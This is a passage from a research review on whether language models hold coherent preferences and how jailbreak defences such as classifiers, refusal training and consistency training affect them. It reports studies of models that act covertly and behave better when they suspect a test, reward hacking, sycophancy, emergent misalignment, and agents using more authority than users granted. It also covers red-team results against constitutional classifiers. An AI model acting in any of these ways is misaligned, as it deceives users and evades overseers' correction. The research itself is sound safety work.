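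A shortfall therefore doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' account. A cycle would be stronger evidence against it, because in their formula the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. No choice of averages and variances fits all three answers. However, the average shortfall combines cycles with milder violations, so it doesn't show how common cycles are.

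### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several orderings and uses one of them each time it answers. This could produce a cycle, as majority voting did in the earlier example of a company board, where each director had transitive preferences over plans X, Y and Z. A model that picked one of the three directors' orderings at random for each answer would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two-thirds of the time.

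Their statistical model gives ordering k a weight π_k, the probability that the language model uses it on a given occasion. Each item i has a score θ_ik in that ordering, and the probability of choosing i over j is

p_k(i over j) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(θ_ik − θ_jk)).

α_k is the chance that the language model picks at random. Some models write that they are doing this when a moral question is too hard. The overall probability is the average of the p_k, weighted by the π_k. The researchers allowed up to five orderings and summarized the weights as an effective number of orderings, which is 2 for two equally weighted orderings and about 1.4 for weights of 90% and 10%.

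On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of orderings was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, 2.57 for human answers, and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. In its single ordering, Gemma 4 spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. DeepSeek's figure is close to the maximum of five, and the method became less reliable with five orderings in trials on artificial data, so 4.89 is better read as "many" than as a count.

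The number of orderings depends on the task as well as the model. Gemma 4 had one ordering for the dilemmas, the half-lives and the cities, but 3.12 for the jokes. Several orderings also don't always mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 had about three for city populations, where there is a correct answer. It placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one, which looks like confusion about a fact.

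To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers predicted choices between pairs of items that they had left out of the fitting. The mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

However, the mixture doesn't explain all the violations. Gemma 4 had one ordering on the moral dilemmas, yet its typical excess shortfall there was 3.3 percentage points. OLMo 3 7B had one ordering for half-lives and an excess of 7.7 points. Such a model might compare different pairs on different grounds, for example by age when the ages differ and by profession otherwise. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that related errors across comparisons could also look like several orderings, and that nobody has yet confirmed the orderings by examining the models' reasoning or internal states. The prompts' wording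 may contribute too, since half the joke prompts told the model that it was a comedian. We would expect a mixture if a model contained several characters with different preferences, but these data don't link any ordering to a character.

### Economic content and irrelevant features

Averaging over order and wording, or analysing each version separately, keeps presentation effects out of the result. Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured those effects directly in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. One option might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%.

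The model had to answer with a single token, a word or part of a word. To choose a token, a language model gives each candidate i a score u_i and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(u_i/τ) / Σⱼ e^(u_j/τ),

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is itself a random utility model, with the scores as utilities. For open models, they can read the scores directly instead of inferring them from repeated choices.

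The proof doesn't make models coherent. Any model that picks tokens this way fits a random utility model on any single prompt, however erratic it is from one prompt to the next. Its preferences are stable only if the scores stay consistent when the prompt changes. The formula makes one such requirement easy to see. Dividing the probability of A by that of B gives

P(A) / P(B) = e^((u_A − u_B)/τ),

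in which no other option appears. Suppose τ is 1 and A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, so the model favours A by 3 to 1. Adding an investment C that is worse than both shouldn't change those odds, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. But a language model computes its scores from the entire prompt, so mentioning C might reduce the difference to 0.7 and the odds to 2 to 1.

The models were at or near perfect on transitivity, on rejecting plainly worse investments, and on responding smoothly to gradual changes in risk and return. They did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives and on valuing the same option equally wherever it appeared in the list. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' ordering of options is relatively stable but the strength of their preferences isn't, so irrelevant features change a choice only when a model is close to indifferent.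 In Sun and colleagues' shopping experiment, cues about pleasure or practicality likewise mattered most when a model was nearly undecided. All twelve models were averse to risk, though to different degrees, and fine-tuning could set a model's risk aversion to a chosen level.

These results matter for jailbreaks because a model's preferences can be almost perfectly transitive and still lack invariance, which both coherence and jailbreak resistance require. A low rate of cycles is therefore weak evidence about how a model will respond to a reworded request.

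### Why the studies disagree

Averaging explains some of the difference. Suppose one model always picks the library when the question is formal and the park when it is casual, while another picks each half the time in both cases. Averaged over the two wordings, both pick the library 50% of the time, so a utility model treats both as indifferent, even though the first model's choice depends entirely on the wording. Averaging over the order of the options hides order effects in the same way. The good fit that Mazeika and colleagues report therefore applies mainly to a model's average choices, whereas a user or an attacker sees its response to one wording at a time.

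The choice of outcomes also affects how coherent a model's preferences appear. Three options can't form a cycle if one loses to both the others, and random groups drawn from a list of kayaks, asteroids and interest rates probably often include a clear loser. The ladder test deliberately uses close versions of the same outcome, so a small fluctuation can reverse the order of two of them. Chawla and colleagues compare items of the same kind, such as pedestrians or isotopes, which may have no obvious ranking for the model. Buchanan and Foster's investments differ in only two numbers, which makes them unusually easy to rank consistently.

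The monotonicity score also counts failures by whole curve. Each ladder curve contains 21 pairs of steps, and a reversal in any one of them fails the curve. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of a reversal, only about 81% of curves would pass (0.99²¹), which is close to the best score in the study. GPT-5.4's 41.3% without reasoning would correspond to about a 4% chance per pair. Reversals aren't independent, and many don't create a cycle, since a win rate that falls from 90% to 80% still leaves the ladder statement ahead. But the calculation shows that much the same behaviour could produce both a cycle rate under 1% and a monotonicity score of 80%.

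The disagreement about scale may partly reflect which models each study compared. Mazeika and colleagues included models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The smallest models may have trouble interpreting the question, so coherence could rise steeply at first and then level off as models get larger. The results from Ajayi and colleagues are evidence against a continued steady rise, but they come mainly from one family of three models.

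### When a model would rather decline

All four studies use forced choice, which is a poor way to test a model that has learned to decline some requests. A model asked which pedestrian should die may have no ranking of pedestrians but firmly prefer not to answer.

Forced choice can make such a model appear to have preferences or to be indifferent. If it follows the instruction and names whichever person comes first, averaging over both orders gives a tie. If it slightly favours one letter or one familiar phrase, the test records that as a preference. A model that does refuse may drop out of the data, because Ajayi et al. and Chawla et al. both discard replies that don't name one of the options. Suppose a model declines 16 times out of 20, picks the athlete three times and picks the executive once. After the refusals are discarded, it appears to choose the athlete 75% of the time, based on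 four answers.

The random-choice term in the mixture model covers cases where a model says it will pick at random and then does so. Buchanan and Foster's completeness index comes closer to measuring reluctance. It is the total probability a model gives to the listed labels, so a model that was likely to begin a refusal would score lower. But a low score could also mean the model was about to begin an explanation or had misunderstood the format.

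Forced-choice tests don't let the model decline, so their scores don't measure the comparison a jailbreak test makes, between refusing and answering. A better test would offer declining as a third option and record how often the model chose it. The tester could then improve one of the other options step by step. A model that preferred to decline should keep declining until the improvement outweighed whatever put it off. Such a test would also show where refusal ranks among the model's preferences.

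## Do defences against jailbreaks change a model's choices or only guard them?

Developers can lower the success rate of jailbreaks by putting a filter around a model or by training the model. A filter can't affect how the model ranks outcomes, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Training does change them, so it might change the ranking, or it might only build something like a filter inside the model.

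| Defence | What goes in | What happens | Could it change how the model ranks outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | The request, the reply, or both | Another program scores the text and can stop the reply | No |
| Internal probe | The model's internal state | A simple formula scores the state and can stop the reply | No |
| Refusal training | Harmful requests with refusals | Refusals become more probable | Possibly, but it may change only how replies begin |
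| Representation training | Harmful and harmless text | The internal states that accompany harmful text change | Possibly, but it mainly targets an ability |
| Deliberative alignment | Requests and a written policy | The model learns to reason about the policy before replying | Yes, if the reasoning carries over to other choices |

### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters of this kind. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content is allowed. In the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the reply as the model writes it.

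According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. The classifiers account for the whole drop, so a preference test on the model they guard would give the same result whether jailbreaks succeeded 86% or 4.4% of the time.

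Some attacks got past the first version because the request and the reply each looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built a classifier that reads the two together. To save money, they run a cheaper check on all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to the classifier. This check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the guarded model's internal state. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

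Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get this system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One attack got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none got all eight. Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design let through 13 attacks of this severity in 695,000 attempts, almost four times the rate.

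A single success is weak evidence for that ratio. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 successes on average, and if the attempts were independent, there would be one success or none about 12% of the time. Expert testers outside the main programme also found universal jailbreaks, which work on most requests in a given area, for a version shortly before the final one. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) later reported an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers.

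In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the older classifiers with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a newer one with Claude Opus 4. They argue that the change of model hardly matters, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. If they are right, swapping in a model with quite different preferences would barely affect the attack success rate.

The probe also leaves the model's choices unchanged, even though it uses the model's internal state. In the experiments on harm and refusal signals, models' internal signals often marked a request as harmful, but the models answered it anyway. A probe can read that signal and stop the reply from outside. Because it only reads the signal, the model would still choose between a library and a park as before.

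### Testing a product that contains several defences

Companies usually combine several defences in their public AI services. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* lists training the model to decline, classifiers that act during a conversation, and later analysis of misuse patterns. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that without these safeguards, Fable 5 would be as capable at hacking as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public.

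Outside testers usually see only the combined result of a model and the defences around it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for the most recent Claude and GPT models, counting a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. This result doesn't show how much of the resistance comes from the model itself.

Defences around a model can also distort a preference test. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a biology question, the system may switch to a less capable model. Soon after launch, even "What is protein?" triggered this. Suppose Fable 5 prefers a new bridge to a new school, while the substitute model prefers the school to a vaccine and the vaccine to the bridge. If every question that mentions the vaccine triggers the switch, the tester will record a cycle of bridge over school, school over vaccine, and vaccine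 over bridge, even though each model's ranking is consistent.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's testing. In the example, such an update could remove the cycle without changing either model's preferences.

Anthropic also has the model assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction, added after each reply, to have Claude judge whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The assessment comes too late to affect the reply. These figures also don't show that Claude answered requests it recognized as harmful,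 because the flagged conversations can include ones where it refused.

### Refusal training

Refusal training changes the model itself, but two findings from 2024 suggested that the change was shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with the text predictors they were built from. On harmful requests, the two differed mostly in the first few tokens of the reply, so the training had mainly taught the models how to begin a reply.

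Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that whether a model refused depended largely on one direction in its internal state. Strengthening the signal along that direction made the model refuse harmless requests too.

The first of these findings is hard to reconcile with a stable ranking, for the same reason as the replies that continued after the harm signal had returned. A check that operates only at the start of a reply seems to guard the model's choices without changing them.

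The single direction is easier to reconcile with a ranking. A model could weigh many considerations and then pass the result through one signal, much as a judge weighs a lot of evidence and then announces one of two verdicts. We can therefore find the signal and still know little about what produced it.

Later work complicated both findings. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that affect refusal. The separate harm signal that Zhao and colleagues measured, and the early attention heads that Yin and colleagues identified in 2026, also suggest that a single direction isn't the whole mechanism. Qi and colleagues showed that training a model to return to refusing after a harmful opening can make refusal less shallow. This made the models more robust, but it doesn't settle whether they rank outcomes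 differently, because a guard can check every sentence as well as the first.

Safety training is also not necessarily shallow. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies of evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap*. They treat it as an unsettled hypothesis, specific to particular models and interventions, that safety training changes a model's output without fully changing its internal representations.

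### Disrupting harmful representations

Another kind of training targets the internal states that accompany harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced a well-known version in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. The developer needs one collection of harmful text and one of harmless text. Let h be the original model's internal state on a passage and h′ the state of the model in training. On harmful passages, training reduces

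max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. On harmless passages, training reduces the distance ‖h − h′‖. The model therefore loses the internal states it used for harmful text and keeps the others. If an attacker gets it to start on something harmful, the reply tends to break down, however the attacker worded the request.

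This defence depends less on wording than a refusal learned for particular prompts does, so it is a more promising source of invariance. But it seems to remove an ability more than it changes a preference, just as someone who forgets how to forge cheques may want to forge them as much as before.

The distance term also discourages wider effects, because it penalizes changes to the model's state on harmless text, which presumably includes text about libraries and parks. If the training works exactly as intended, the model's choices among permitted outcomes will be no more or less coherent than before.

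### Reasoning from a written policy

Deliberative alignment is the defence most likely to change a model's choices more widely. OpenAI's researchers Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Deliberative Alignment*. It applies to models that write out their reasoning before they reply, and it has four main steps:

1. The developer gives a model a request together with the relevant part of a safety policy, and the model writes out reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by a reply.
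2. A judge model that can see the policy selects the best examples.
3. The developer trains the model on these examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to recall the policy for itself.
4. In further training, a judge that can see the policy rewards good replies.

Guan and colleagues report that this made OpenAI's models more resistant to jailbreaks and less likely to refuse harmless requests. The models also improved on kinds of input that the safety training hadn't covered, so they had apparently learned more than a list of suspicious phrases.

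There is good reason to expect this method to generalize further than ordinary refusal training. A model that works out what a request is for and then consults a policy can connect recognizing harm to refusing. It could apply the same reasoning to choices that don't involve refusal, such as whether to tell a user about a mistake.

The strongest evidence for a wider effect comes from Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to reason from principles against covert action, such as secretly withholding information from a user. Across 26 kinds of situation outside the training, the rate of covert action by one of them, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. In these tests the models were choosing how to carry out a task, so a better habit of refusing can't explain the result.

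Part of the reduction in covert action might come from the models recognizing the tests. After training, the models mentioned more often in their reasoning that someone might be evaluating them, and Schoen and colleagues found that this awareness reduced covert action. A model that acts openly only when it suspects a test hasn't acquired a stable preference for openness.

Some direct evidence also indicates that deliberative alignment doesn't guarantee coherent preferences. OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train its open GPT-OSS models, according to their model card (2025), but GPT-OSS 20B's choices in the moral dilemmas still contained the cycle that Chawla and colleagues reported. They didn't test a version without the policy training, so the method might have made such cycles rarer without eliminating them.

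The method doesn't reward coherent preferences. A safety policy on forged cheques has no bearing on whether a library is better than a park, so a model could follow it perfectly and still choose between the two arbitrarily. The policy could make such choices more coherent only indirectly, if the model learned to look for general reasons and carried that habit over to other questions.

### Models that comply and models that become misaligned

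If refusals reflected a model's values, training that damages one should damage the other. Betley and colleagues tested this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026) by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

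For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests. This copy complied far more often than the one trained on insecure code, but it rarely gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. It would therefore have scored as safer on a jailbreak test, even though it spoke in favour of enslaving people.

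The same kind of insecure code didn't produce broad misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for it for a security class. Something about the assistant's apparent intentions seems to have spread to other topics, and a count of refusals doesn't measure that.

These results show that a model's refusals can vary separately from its expressed values. They don't show the same for the coherence of its preferences, because even an agent that wants to enslave humanity could have coherent preferences. The insecure-code model's preferences probably weren't coherent, since it gave ordinary answers to most of the same questions. A mixture of several rankings, like the one Chawla and colleagues propose, could produce that pattern.

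In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) looked at whether jailbreak scores predict how a model changes in later training. They trained 11 small open models to please simulated users. Half the users wanted encouragement for a bad decision, such as taking up smoking to stay thin, or agreement with their political views. The others were more open to caution or balance. They measured how much more a model indulged the first group than the second.

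If jailbreak resistance protected models against this, more resistant models would have shown a smaller gap, giving a clearly negative correlation. The correlations in the three settings were −0.09, 0.07 and 0.21. With only 11 models, a correlation has to be around 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate relationship is still possible. A test of how readily models agree with a user's stated opinion correlated much more strongly with the gap in one setting, at −0.87.

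Safety training may still have helped in ways that the jailbreak score missed. When models acted as therapists, two models of about 7 billion parameters that started the experiment without safety training became highly exploitative, while chat models of the same size mostly didn't. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, but the two models also lacked ordinary training in following instructions, which might have taught them how a therapist should behave.

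### Side effects of safety training

Safety training can affect behaviour unrelated to refusing. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons before it answers, on 1,000 harmful questions. They paired the questions either with a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a direct refusal, or with longer reasoning written for each question.

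| Version of the model | Harmful answers | Average accuracy on maths and science |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| With direct refusals added | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| With longer safety reasoning added | 30.8% | 56.3% |

Training on direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. Perhaps the short, fixed reasoning in those examples taught the model to stop reasoning early, even about maths. The longer examples reduced accuracy less but were also less effective at preventing harmful answers. On another reasoning model, LIMO32B, the longer examples lowered accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 49.5% to 41.4% and left the share of harmful answers at about 30%.

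A developer who trains only on refusals can therefore change a model's other behaviour by accident, but there is no reason to expect this to make the model's preferences more coherent. In the ladder tests by Ajayi and colleagues, the GPT-5.4 models were more consistent when they reasoned first, so training that cuts reasoning short could make preferences less coherent. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy and harmful answers, so their results don't settle whether this happens.

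The effects of training can also last. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four small open models first to be safe and then to be helpful. The models used tools in simulated tasks, and another model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Most requests were legitimate, so safety usually meant carrying them out carefully.

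In one task, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of diabetes medicine without saying by how much. Before the safety training, a Qwen model guessed a dose and changed the patient's record. Afterwards, it asked the user to confirm the dose.

Plaut measured persistence as

(S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help),

where S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. If these were 2.4, 1.2 and 2.2, persistence would be 1.0/1.2, or 83%. The actual average was 84%. When Plaut reversed the order, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived the safety training.

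Asking about a dose is a choice among permitted actions, so this training changed more than refusals. Whether the models learned to weigh safety against helpfulness is less clear. Across all the training schemes, gains in one came with losses in the other, even when Plaut trained for both at once. Yet the training data contained strategies that scored well on both, such as looking up the missing information before acting. An agent that valued both and could use those strategies would have chosen them. The models may have lacked the skill to use them, or they may have learned a general habit of stopping to ask.

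Earlier studies of chat models found that further training, even on harmless material, can weaken refusals. Their tasks and training methods differ too much from Plaut's to show whether careful habits last longer than refusals. Plaut also used only one benchmark and one training method, and hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

### Restraint in agents

All four of Plaut's models had already been through their developers' safety training, but they scored poorly on safety at the start. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that we should expect such failures because refusal is the wrong thing to train and measure once a model can act. A poison recipe is harmful whoever asks for it, but deleting a file may be harmful or helpful, depending on whether the user authorized it.

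The usual score gives an agent credit for refusing malicious requests and carrying out harmless ones. Li and Zhao would instead require an action to satisfy three conditions:

- *Competence*: it does what the user wanted.
- *Restraint*: it uses no more authority than the user granted.
- *Resistance*: it isn't under the control of an attacker.

Suppose a user asks two agents to tidy a folder. One uses a tool that can reach only that folder, and the other uses one that can reach the whole account. The request is harmless and neither agent refuses, so both get full marks on the usual score, but only the first shows restraint. In a study that Li and Zhao cite, models used only the authority they needed in fewer than 15% of requests, with no attacker involved.

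Li and Zhao also claim that training can't produce restraint, because the text a model reads doesn't state how much authority the user has granted. They want a separate program to check each action against the user's permissions, which would be another guard. The claim about training seems too strong. Users often state limits, and a model that isn't sure can ask, as Plaut's models learned to do on tasks outside their training. Their point about measurement doesn't depend on that claim, since a score based only on refusing and complying can't distinguish the two agents with the folder.

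The choice between the two tools is also closer to a preference test than a jailbreak test, because both options are permitted. Li and Zhao suggest that models favour broad tools partly because those tools have fewer details to fill in. A tester could make both tools equally easy to use and see whether the model still picks the broad one. If it switched to the narrow tool, its earlier choices would have reflected convenience more than any preference for greater access.

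## Does training for the same answer across wordings make a model more coherent?

Most training against jailbreaks teaches a model what to refuse, whereas consistency training teaches it to respond the same way to related inputs, using its own responses as the target. If any defence makes a model's preferences more coherent, it is most likely this one, because it directly targets invariance, which jailbreak resistance and preference coherence both require.

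### Training on the model's own answers

Models often behave well when someone asks plainly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use these plain answers to train against two failures. One is jailbreaks, and the other is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong. The simpler version of their method works on the model's output:

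1. Take a clean prompt, such as a plain request for a guide to forging cheques.
2. Record the model's own reply, which here would be a refusal.
3. Make a wrapped prompt by adding text that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a role-play setting or the user's opinion.
4. Train the model to give the recorded reply to the wrapped prompt.

Nobody has to write a correct answer for each wrapped prompt. If the developer changes its policy and the model's answers to the unwrapped prompts change with it, the developer can generate new training data from those answers.

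The activation version works on the model's internal state while it reads the prompt. Irpan and colleagues first tried copying the internal states from a clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the wrapped prompt. This raised the rate at which the model resisted a user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Copying the states at only one layer (one stage of the model's processing) raised it to 65%.

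A developer can't do this for real users, because it would need a clean version of every prompt. The activation version therefore trains the model to produce similar states by itself. Let h(t, l) be the state at position t and layer l in the model being trained, and h₀(t, l) the state in the original model. Training reduces the average, over positions and layers, of

‖h(t, l; wrapped) − h₀(t, l; clean)‖².

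If a state had only two numbers, (3, 1) for the clean prompt and (1, 2) for the wrapped one, the squared distance between them would be 2² + 1² = 5. The clean state stays fixed, so training can reduce the distance only by changing how the model processes the wrapped prompt. Irpan and colleagues compare only the text that both prompts end with, because training on every position made the model behave erratically.

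### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The largest model they trained was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from Google, with its reasoning turned off. The first four rows of the table come from models trained on jailbreaks, and the last two from models trained on sycophancy.

| Test | Before | Output version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
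| Successful jailbreaks, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |
| Wrong suggestions resisted | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| General knowledge questions correct | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The output version made jailbreaks much rarer, including on a test set that mixed familiar attacks with new ones. Its effect on sycophancy was small, and the activation version's was within the margin of error, but Gemini had little room to improve. On Gemma 3 27B, the two versions raised resistance to wrong suggestions from 67.8% to 79.5% and 80.1%.

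The drop in jailbreaks is weaker evidence of invariance than it appears. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, so every target was a refusal. A model could fit those examples by learning either to ignore the wrapping or to refuse anything that looks wrapped.

The harmless requests in WildJailbreak imitate the style of an attack, so a model that ignored style should keep answering them. The output version's answer rate on them was 25 percentage points lower than the original model's, which suggests that it had partly learned to refuse the style. The activation version still answered almost all of them, but it stopped far fewer attacks.

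Some of this loss may be avoidable. Irpan and colleagues didn't train on any harmless requests, as developers normally would, and they say that milder training settings reduce helpfulness less. The figures are also imprecise. The WildJailbreak test had only 105 prompts, and the judge's labels for whether the model had refused a harmless request matched the researchers' labels on 79% of a deliberately difficult sample.

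The sycophancy data have a similar weakness. In every training example, the user favours a wrong answer, so the model could learn to distrust users' suggestions instead of ignoring them. The test used wrong suggestions too. A test of invariance would also need to check whether the model still picks the right answer when the user suggests it.

### One method for two problems

The same method can reduce both jailbreaks and sycophancy, but this doesn't show that both depend on one underlying property, such as how firmly a model holds its own views. If they do, training that strengthens this property might also make the model's preferences more stable.

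The experiments don't establish that training for the same answer across wordings makes a model more coherent. Irpan and colleagues trained separate models on separate data for sycophancy and jailbreaks, and they don't report whether training on one reduced the other. The same method could reduce both problems even if training on one had no effect on the other.

Direct preference optimization, a common technique that trains a model towards one reply and away from another, was tested as a comparison and also gave different results on the two problems. Irpan and colleagues used it to push Gemini towards its clean reply and away from its wrapped one. The jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm fell to 3.5%, but the model trained on sycophancy got worse at resisting wrong suggestions, falling from 86.0% to 73.0%. On the small Gemma 2 2B, the technique worked better against sycophancy than either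 version of consistency training.

Even on sycophancy alone, the output and activation versions seem to change a model in different ways. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with each version, and both reduced sycophancy. They also tracked the quantity that the other version tries to reduce. Output training moved the internal states for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, while activation training barely made the model more likely to give the clean reply to the wrapped prompt.

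Models can therefore learn to answer two prompts alike without processing them alike. This matters for preferences because the output version might have taught the model to detect the user's opinion and compensate for it, rather than to settle on one view of the question. The experiment doesn't show whether that happened, and the researchers didn't repeat it on jailbreaks.

### Which kinds of incoherence could it remove?

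Consistency training could remove preference cycles that depend on wording. In the earlier example, the cycle arose because a ban blocked the forging guide only when someone described it plainly. If training made the model refuse the indirect description too, the guide would be unavailable under both wordings, and the cycle would disappear.

Other cycles would survive this training. Suppose that a model, when asked plainly, picks the poem over the letter, the letter over the sum, and the sum over the poem. If a developer trains it on these answers, it will learn to make the same three choices inside a story, in a casual tone, and after the user gives an opinion. Its choices will then stay the same across all these wordings and still form a cycle, because the training only makes the model answer each question consistently, without checking whether its answers to different questions fit together.

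Irpan and colleagues measured refusals, sycophancy and general knowledge. They didn't test whether the models' choices among outcomes became more transitive, or how the models traded one good off against another. They also didn't test unrelated cues, such as the sentence about a treat that made shopping models more likely to buy the premium product. A developer could train on that cue too, using the same purchase prompt without the sentence as the clean prompt, and the model's choices would probably become steadier.

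But somebody would first have to decide that the sentence was irrelevant and not a clue to what the shopper wants. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to choose the clean prompts and the wrappings, and that a model might learn to ignore too much. The training can't determine which descriptions count as the same option, because people already decide that when they choose the prompts and wrappings.

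Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for this kind of training in *Position*. They argue that many failures of language models arise because developers specify and evaluate behaviour one input and output at a time. They regard methods for making a model robust to attacks and methods for making its factual claims consistent with one another as special cases of "consistency optimization", and conclude that developers can use the same tools for both.

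The same training procedure may work for both robustness and transitivity, but that doesn't imply that progress on one carries over to the other. Robustness concerns a model's responses to two versions of one request, while transitivity concerns how its answers to three different choices fit together. A model could give the same answer to each question however it is worded and still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

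Pres and colleagues also propose training models to behave as they describe themselves. This might connect refusals to preferences more directly. If a model says it won't help anyone forge cheques, that rule is about content, so following it would mean refusing however the request is worded. However, the model could also become consistent by changing its description, for example to say that it refuses plain requests but answers the same requests when they appear in stories.

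### When the model's own answers are the problem

Consistency training relies on the model responding well to plain requests. Irpan and colleagues note that it could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, which is why they filtered their data. If a model answers a plain request for the forging guide, that answer becomes the target for every wrapped version of the request, and the model's answers become more consistent across wordings as its attack success rate approaches 100%.

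Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this risk by deliberately giving 108 open models one of four faults:

- *Reward hacking*: scoring well on a task without doing what the task intended, for example by writing code that only passes the listed tests.
- *Emergent misalignment*: bad behaviour on many topics after narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice.
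- *Spurious correlation*: relying on an irrelevant clue, such as rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambience.
- *Sycophancy*: confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, after training on about 20 problems that the user had got right.

They then applied seven consistency methods. In five, the model generates its own training examples, for instance by choosing the reply it is most confident in, revising a draft, or keeping only answers that agree across formats. The other two are the output and activation versions that Irpan and colleagues used. The table shows how often the fault became rarer across all seven methods, and the average change for the last two.

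| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer | Change, output version | Change, activation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly fell, while sycophancy mostly rose. Irpan and colleagues got the opposite result on sycophancy, which Africa and Mani attribute to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly sound. The models with an induced fault often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, so the training reinforced those answers.

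The large reductions in the last two columns may partly reflect damage to the models. After the output and activation versions, the models averaged about 26% and 28% on a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. After the other five methods, they averaged about 52%. A model that can no longer answer simple questions may also be unable to exploit a badly designed test.

### Selecting answers or just repeating them?

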